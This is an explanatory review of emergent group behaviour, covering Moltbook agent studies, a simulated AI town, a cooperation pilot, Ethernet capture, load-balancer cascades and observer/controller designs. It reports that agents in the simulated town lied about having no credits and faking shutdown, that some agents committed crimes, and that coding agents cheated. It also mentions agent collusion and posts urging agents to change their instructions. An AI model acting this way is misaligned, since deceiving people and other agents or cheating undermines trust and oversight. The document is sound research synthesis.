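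### Interaction without lasting influence

Even if people started the famous posts, agents could still have influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ran two tests:

- **Feedback.** They compared ten posts by an agent with its next ten, to see whether it moved towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. As a baseline, they shuffled the popularity scores.
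- **Contact.** They checked whether an agent's next 20 posts were closer than its previous 20 to a post it had just commented on. As a baseline, they used random posts from the same day.

In both tests, the real results largely overlapped with the baseline. The most influential accounts also changed from day to day. When the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts, only one received valid recommendations.

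Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence". Their tests cover the general content of an agent's later posts, so they could miss a single borrowed phrase or link. *Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for such borrowing by tracing posts that urged agents to repeat a message or change their instructions. In data up to 18 March, one or a few accounts wrote most of the posts in each apparent outbreak, which ended soon after those accounts stopped posting.

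Communities on Moltbook became more distinct over time, but apparently without agents changing one another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 communities over 100 days of data. The average difference between their vocabularies, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Agents that stayed a long time did not change their language to match their community's. Newcomers tended to join communities that already wrote as they did, and agents that fitted in stayed longer.

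This group-level pattern is real, but sorting produces it. Tracking the same agents over time shows that members had not learned from one another, although someone who looked only at the communities' vocabularies would probably conclude that they had.

The agents' design may explain why influence was so weak. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* describes them as having no apparent long-term memory of their own experiences, but Li, Li and Zhou list agent-level memory as a feature of Moltbook. If most agents remembered little from one thread to the next, these results would not apply to agents that remember more.

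### Could Moltbook solve problems together?

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) define collective intelligence as a group result better than the best member could achieve alone. They used planted agents to post three kinds of task on Moltbook.

| Task | Posts | No outside comment | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 0.14% of discussions reached the right answer |
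| Simple arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Continue a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments were right |

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% of the exam questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. On the 35 questions that drew comments on Moltbook, the discussions reached the right answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Sonnet and 14.3% for GPT-5.2. Moltbook clearly fails the definition, but most of the difference reflects agents' willingness to reply, because the models had to answer every question while agents on the forum could ignore them. The arithmetic task supports this explanation, since nearly every agent that tried it combined the scattered facts correctly.

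Silence may not have been normal on Moltbook. In the data that Li, Li and Zhou used, 81% of posts had comments. Spam may account for much of the contrast with the planted posts. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. The planted posts may also have been unusually easy to ignore. Researchers testing what these agents can do together would have to make sure that the agents take part.

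### Eleven indicators for a small world

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a simulated town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools. The agents needed resources to survive and could vote on laws. The researchers ran five such worlds for 15 days, four with a different model each and the fifth with a mix of all four. They measured each world with eleven indicators, shown here for the three worlds that still had agents at the end.

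| Indicator | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Crimes: assault, theft and arson | 0 | Rose throughout | 237 |
| Votes in favour of proposals | 98% | 55–85% | About 55% |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 |
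| Declared relationships, as a share of possible pairs | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Inequality of credits (0 is equal, 1 is most unequal) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| New tools created | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the agents died in the worlds that ran on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini.

The indicators reveal behaviour that a single score would hide. The Claude world had no crime but the most confirmed deceptions. Agents there told others they had no credits left and would shut down, when records showed they still had some. Checking the records was essential because the researchers could confirm only 12 of the 28 deceptions that an AI classifier had flagged in the mixed world.

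The indicators mostly add up what individual agents did, so differences between the single-model worlds could come from the models alone, without any group effect. Comparing the same model's behaviour among different agents is more informative. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the Grok-only world and 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of the surrounding agents restrained the Grok agents.

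That explanation is plausible but unproven. The Grok world lasted less than four days, so its rate comes from a much shorter period. The mixed world had only three Grok agents. The published figures cover one run of each world. The researchers say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, but they do not claim that the surrounding agents caused the change. Comparing several runs of each world over the same days would be a stronger test.

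### Can agents with nothing at stake cooperate?

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, object to the agents themselves rather than to the design of any one experiment. They argue that cooperation is a problem only for someone who could gain by letting the group down. A language model learns to predict text about people in that position, but the outcome never affects the model. They conclude that such models cannot show real cooperation, bargaining or punishment, however well they imitate these behaviours. They exempt conventions and the spread of opinions, which do not depend on the agents having interests, so the objection does not apply to the naming game.

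A pilot used 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four shared a stock of supplies for eight rounds, and each agent could draw up to 36 units per round. In one version, the supplies an agent drew had no later effect. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units per round, and left the game if the reserve ran out. An agent in this version had to draw more than 13.75 units per round on average to last all eight rounds.

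The agents then stated how much they would take if the others took various amounts. None was a free rider, an agent that takes the maximum whatever the others do. In a well-known experiment with people, about 30% were free riders. When there was a reserve to protect, 22% to 32% of the agents in each family ran out of supplies.

The pilot can't support the conclusion, as Downes and colleagues largely acknowledge, because the game contained no conflict of interest. The program granted every request in full, even when the stock was too low to cover it, and an empty stock always refilled to 30 units, so it could never collapse. However much one agent took, the others still received all they requested, and there was nothing to free-ride on. The human figure also comes from a different game.

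Downes and colleagues see the agents that ran out as evidence that models follow the story in the prompt rather than the real payoffs. But the agents could not know that the stock was safe, and a person who read about a limited shared stock might also have held back.

Other evidence points against the broad claim. Downes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models did free-ride in public goods games. In the simulated town, where running out of resources had lasting consequences, the agents that lied about their credits also tried to gain at others' expense. Downes and colleagues can reply that these agents were acting out payoffs described to them, with no interests of their own. That reply makes the claim hard to refute by observing behaviour, because any other selfish act could also be imitation.

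The objection is strongest against using language models to learn why people cooperate. A model may reproduce a human pattern for a different reason, and then respond differently when conditions change. The objection matters less for studies of AI systems themselves. Lee and colleagues require only that an agent can pursue an objective that conflicts with those of others, and this objective may be its user's. If an agent bargains for a customer, the other side needs to know whether it will break an agreement when doing so is advantageous, even if the agent itself has nothing to lose.

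Downes and colleagues propose a better experiment that would limit requests to what the stock holds and let the stock run out. It would also include agents that see a falling reserve but stay in the game when it reaches zero, to separate the effect of real consequences from the effect of extra arithmetic in the prompt. They predict that only agents trained on the consequences of their own choices will show a human-like mix of cooperators and free riders. If untrained agents showed the same mix, that would seriously weaken the argument.

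## How can emergent behaviour be managed?

Engineers had to deal with harmful group behaviour long before language models. In 2006, Mogul warned in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that growing software systems would show more of it, and called for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce it. His examples include the Ethernet capture effect, in which one computer keeps a shared cable to itself, and failures of load balancers, the programs that divide requests among servers.

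### How one computer captures a cable

The original Ethernet connected every computer to one cable. If two transmitted at once, their packets collided and both had to try again. Mogul and Kantarjiev (2019), in *Retrospective on "Measured Capacity of an Ethernet"*, explain that each computer then waited a random time before retrying. According to University of Washington lecture slides, the wait was 0 or 1 units after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, 0 to 7 after the third, and so on up to 1,023. Once a computer got its packet through, it went back to the shortest range for its next one.

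On a crowded cable this works well, because longer waits spread the computers out. It goes wrong when just two computers, A and B, always have something to send. Suppose they collide, A draws 0 and B draws 1. A transmits first, and its next packet then collides with the one B is still trying to send. A draws 0 or 1 again because this packet is new, but B has to draw from 0 to 3. If A keeps winning, the odds move further in its favour:

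| Collisions so far on B's packet | A's possible waits | B's possible waits | A goes first | B goes first | They collide again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0–1 | 0–3 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0–1 | 0–7 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| 4 | 0–1 | 0–15 | 91% | 3% | 6% |

Losing once makes B more likely to lose again, even though both computers follow the rule exactly and the rule doesn't give A priority.

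Mogul, Kantarjiev and David Boggs may have measured this effect six years before anyone explained it. In 1988 they tested an Ethernet with up to 24 fast computers and noticed that when three were sending, one often gave way to the other two for several rounds. They recorded the unfairness as a standard deviation but did not investigate it further. Mogul and Kantarjiev write that understanding it would have saved their employer the cost of redesigning a network chip.

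Ramakrishnan and Yang, who identified the effect in 1994, proposed a different waiting rule for a computer that tries to transmit again straight after an uninterrupted turn. In their simulations, this rule overcame the unfairness. The lasting solution was to replace the shared cable in wired networks with switches, so computers no longer compete for the cable.

### How a safety check empties a pool of servers

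The family-history company Ancestry (2013) described how load balancing failed on its website. Monitors checked each server's health and removed failing servers from the pool. When one overloaded server began to return errors, the monitors removed it. The remaining servers took on its load, became overloaded and failed their checks too. Engineers tried to put servers back, but the pool still shrank to zero.

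Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 960 arrive each second, so each server gets 96. If one slows down for a moment and the monitor removes it, the other nine get about 107 each, which is more than they can handle, so they slow down and are removed too. Removing a server makes sense if it is broken, but makes things worse if the whole pool is short of capacity. Limiting how many servers the monitor may remove would break this loop, but it would also leave some broken servers in service.

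Such a loop can also keep running after its original cause has gone. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes network links that became unevenly loaded after a large data transfer, a hardware failure or a spike in database queries, and stayed that way after the trigger had passed. The variety of triggers made it hard to separate cause from effect.

Calling these problems emergent rather than ordinary bugs affects where engineers look for the cause, because they could test every Ethernet computer separately and never find capture. The label hardly matters to someone repairing a website, however, and a sceptic can call all of these problems ordinary bugs. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a class discussion of Mogul's paper, reasonably argues that a software architect, unlike an ant in a colony, usually has a view of the whole system, so an architect who fails to predict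 its behaviour has built it badly.

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby also suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance", but takes the failures seriously. Engineers may prove that components A and B work together, and that A and C do, without noticing that C can disturb the interaction between A and B. Rushby traces such failures to ignorance of what the system must do, how its components can behave, or how they interact. Engineers can reduce that ignorance before release, which is mainly what simulation does. They can also block unplanned interactions, as the switches did, or build the system to adapt to unexpected events.

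### Choosing the agents' rules by simulation

Chen and colleagues compare earlier projects and mark only three as managing emergent behaviour. Two of these use the box-pushing task. Ming and colleagues gave the agents rules, while Jiang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning. Both teams wanted the agents to save time and energy and succeed reliably.

It is hard to work backwards from those goals to rules for a single agent, so designers work forwards. One common method uses a surrogate model, a simple formula that stands in for a slow simulation:

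1. Choose the settings to vary, such as how far an agent keeps from its neighbours.
2. Simulate the team at a sample of settings and record the results.
3. Fit a formula that estimates the results at settings nobody has simulated.
4. Search the formula for the settings that come closest to the goals, and simulate those as a check.

Goals usually conflict, so "closest" needs a definition. Both teams used a method called the compromise decision support problem, which gives each goal a target and minimises the weighted sum of the shortfalls. If the targets are 40 time steps and 100 units of energy, a setting that takes 50 steps and uses 100 units misses the first target by 25% and meets the second. Another setting that takes 44 steps and uses 110 units misses both by 10%. The second setting is better if the goals have equal weights, but the first is better if time has less than 40% of the total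 weight. The designer still has to decide how much each goal matters, but the weights make that decision explicit.

The surrogate model needs care because a smooth formula can hide a sudden change. On a busy road, for example, slightly more traffic can make speeds collapse. If the designer simulates only a few traffic levels on either side of that point, the formula may show a gentle decline. With trained agents, testing one team is little help in predicting how the next will behave. Chen and colleagues found that different random starting settings produced different patterns of leadership, though they acknowledge that box-pushing is a simplified task and that their team was small.

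### A runway alarm that helped less than expected

Air traffic is a more demanding case because it involves pilots, controllers, machines and procedures. *Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016) recommends simulating future designs early to find unanticipated risks. It describes a study of a runway that some aircraft used for take-off while others frequently crossed it. The proposed design included an alarm to alert the controller when two aircraft were using the runway at once.

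Early assessments used fault trees and event trees, diagrams of how failures combine and what follows from them, and indicated that the alarm would reduce the risk significantly. In later Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with random variation, the reduction was small. In most cases where the alarm gave the controller enough time to warn a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the problem and begun to solve it. When neither pilot had noticed, the warning often came too late.

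A hypothetical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose pilots alone would resolve 90 of 100 conflicts, and the alarm alone would resolve 80. If their successes were independent, only 2 conflicts would remain with both in use. But if 79 of the 80 conflicts the alarm resolves are ones the pilots would resolve anyway, it resolves only 1 of the other 10, and 9 remain.

The simulation revealed this because it included the timing of everyone's actions, but it could still miss an interaction that the modellers left out. Blom and colleagues also list simulation with human participants among the established tools. This helps find missing interactions because real pilots and controllers can do things that no modeller thought of.

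### An observer and a controller

Designers cannot simulate every situation in advance. Organic computing, a research field that aims to give technical systems some of the adaptability of living things, therefore leaves part of the work until the system is running. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) proposed a general design in which the agents organise themselves while a second layer watches for unwanted results and responds.

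Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, tested the design on simulated chickens. In crowded cages, real chickens chase and peck a wounded bird, and farms can lose up to half their animals this way. The simulation puts 40 chickens on a 30 by 30 grid. Each chicken follows any wounded chicken it perceives, as well as other chickens that are following one, so a cluster forms around the victim. Each peck reduces the victim's energy by one unit. A victim left alone recovers one unit per step.

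The controller's only tool is noise. A frightened chicken runs out of the noisy area and then ignores wounded birds for five steps. The loop works as follows:

1. The observer records the chickens' states, including their positions.
2. It calculates how strongly they are clustering, using an entropy measure, and estimates where clusters are about to form.
3. It passes a summary to the controller.
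4. The controller decides whether to make noise, and with what duration and intensity.
5. The chickens react by their own rules, and the observer measures again.

The simplest controller applies one fixed rule whenever clustering passes a threshold. Another uses a learning classifier system, a set of if-then rules that the program scores by their results and gradually improves. A further level can test rules in a simulation first, so that the controller doesn't have to learn everything from real mistakes. Richter judged the controllers by how many chickens died. He found that the speed of learning depended largely on how the designer had divided the task into smaller ones, so the approach still requires a lot of design work.

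Richter required that the controller only guide the chickens, never command them, and that the chickens be able to carry on if someone switches it off. The second requirement is a sensible safeguard when a faulty controller stops working, because the system is then no worse off than it was without one. A faulty controller that keeps running and makes noise at random could do more harm than one that is off.

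The observer's entropy measure is also limited because it depends on how many chickens share each column of the grid, but not on how far apart the columns are. If half the chickens stand in column 1 and half in column 2, the entropy of their horizontal positions is 1 bit. If the chickens in column 2 move to column 30, the entropy is still 1 bit, even though one crowd has split into two at opposite walls. A controller that uses only this number could make noise in the wrong place.

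### Adjusting a swarm by its entropy

In a 2021 study, Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi also used entropy, but changed the system's parameters instead of disturbing the agents. They tested this in a simulation of NASA's Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm, a proposed mission in which many small spacecraft would explore asteroids together. A feedback loop measured entropy while the swarm was running and adjusted the parameters to suit the mission's goals. Chen and colleagues report in their comparison that this improved the swarm's coordination and efficiency.

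Boids can illustrate the principle. Suppose a flock has to search an area, and its designer wants headings to have an entropy of about 1 bit, between the 2 bits of a scattered group and the 0 bits of perfect alignment. The loop would then:

1. Measure the entropy of the headings.
2. Compare it with the target of 1 bit.
3. Strengthen the alignment rule if the entropy is too high, or weaken it if it is too low.
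4. Wait for the flock to respond, then repeat.

The loop has to wait between corrections. If the flock needs twenty steps to respond but the loop corrects it at every step, the loop will keep strengthening alignment long after it has done enough, and then overshoot in the other direction. Reaching the target entropy is also not enough, because a flock flying towards the asteroid can have exactly the same entropy as one flying away from it. The loop therefore needs a separate measure of whether the flock is performing its task.

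Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi (2022) later moved towards advice. In *Guided self-organization through an entropy-based self-advising approach*, they propose that a system should produce guidelines about its own context, because changing surroundings can lead it into behaviour that conflicts with its goals. This is close to Richter's condition that a controller should guide rather than command.

Adding an observer and a controller to a group of agents also gives the agents something new to interact with, and this supervising layer can malfunction. Surfing Complexity's *You’ll never see attrition referenced in an RCA* quotes an account of an Amazon cloud failure in which health checks began before new servers' network settings had spread through the system. Healthy equipment failed its checks, was taken out of service, passed the next check and was put back. This switching increased the load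 on the health-checking system, which slowed down and caused further removals.

### Groups of language-model agents

The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, contains the most detailed proposals for newer agents. It sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. The report also lists seven risk factors, including "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities its members lack.

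Hammond and colleagues criticise developers for testing AI systems mostly in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. They recommend testing groups of systems for dangerous abilities and running open-ended simulations, then checking how well both match real use. To reduce the risks, they suggest secure protocols for interactions between agents, ways for agents to reward or penalise one another, and research on keeping large networks stable. Most of these proposals need further research before an operator could use them.

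Some experiments have since tested simpler controls, such as Riedl's instruction to consider the other agents, with mixed results. In Vaid's experiments, little of the earlier cheating continued when a new agent took over with only written notes. Such a handover resembles what Rushby calls partitioning, which means closing off the paths by which one component can affect another. For language-model agents, those paths are mostly text in shared records, messages and conversation histories. An operator can easily cut them, but hiding a coding agent's cheats from its teammates this way would also hide its good solutions. Filtering the record seems better than removing it, but a filter only catches cheats that somebody has thought to describe.

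Operators can also try to replace a bad convention by adding a few agents that always follow a better one. In the naming game, a small committed minority could sometimes overturn a convention this way. An attacker could use the same method to establish a bad convention.

### Flexibility and predictability

All these methods trade some flexibility for predictability, or the reverse. Richter admits that "controlled self-organisation" may be a contradiction, since emergence works upwards from the parts while engineers design downwards from goals. Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer (2015), in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, describe organic computing as moving design decisions from design time to run time and making the system responsible for them. The system can then handle situations its designers never considered, but the system running a month after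 release may differ from the one they tested.

The formal guarantees proved by Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply to agents with a known program. If a controller keeps rewriting the agents' rules, engineers must either produce a new proof after every change or restrict the controller to rules they have already checked. Restriction is probably better when failure has serious consequences, because it stops the controller from using a learned rule that nobody has seen before, although it also excludes some good solutions.

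Rushby notes that more independent components can make a system less tightly coupled, so a failure spreads less easily. But intelligent components can also work against the system's goals, as Rushby says the pilots did on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

Another option is to limit the outcome and leave the details to the agents. Blom and colleagues say that air traffic largely avoids the sudden collapses seen in road traffic because authorities cap the number of flights. The cap keeps traffic below the level at which small delays grow into large ones, so nobody has to predict how each delay would spread. However, it leaves some capacity unused on days when nothing would have gone wrong.

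Air traffic is also among the best evidence that people can manage emergent behaviour outside simulation. Safety has improved while traffic has grown steadily, and Blom and colleagues credit decades of gradual change, including improvements after accident investigations. This is convincing evidence that the whole system of rules, training and equipment works, but it doesn't show how much any one measure contributed. Improving safety this way is also slow, and people died in many of the accidents that led to changes.

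The more general methods have less evidence behind them. The results for box-pushing, chickens and the NASA swarm all come from simulations, where the researchers could measure everything and a failure did no harm. The fixes in live systems have mostly been narrower, such as the move from shared cables to switches. A narrow fix has already worked on one group of language-model agents. Moltbook's operators nearly stopped the flood of comments from four accounts, which was possible because the accounts were few and easy to identify. They could not target a habit spread thinly across thousands of agents in the same way.
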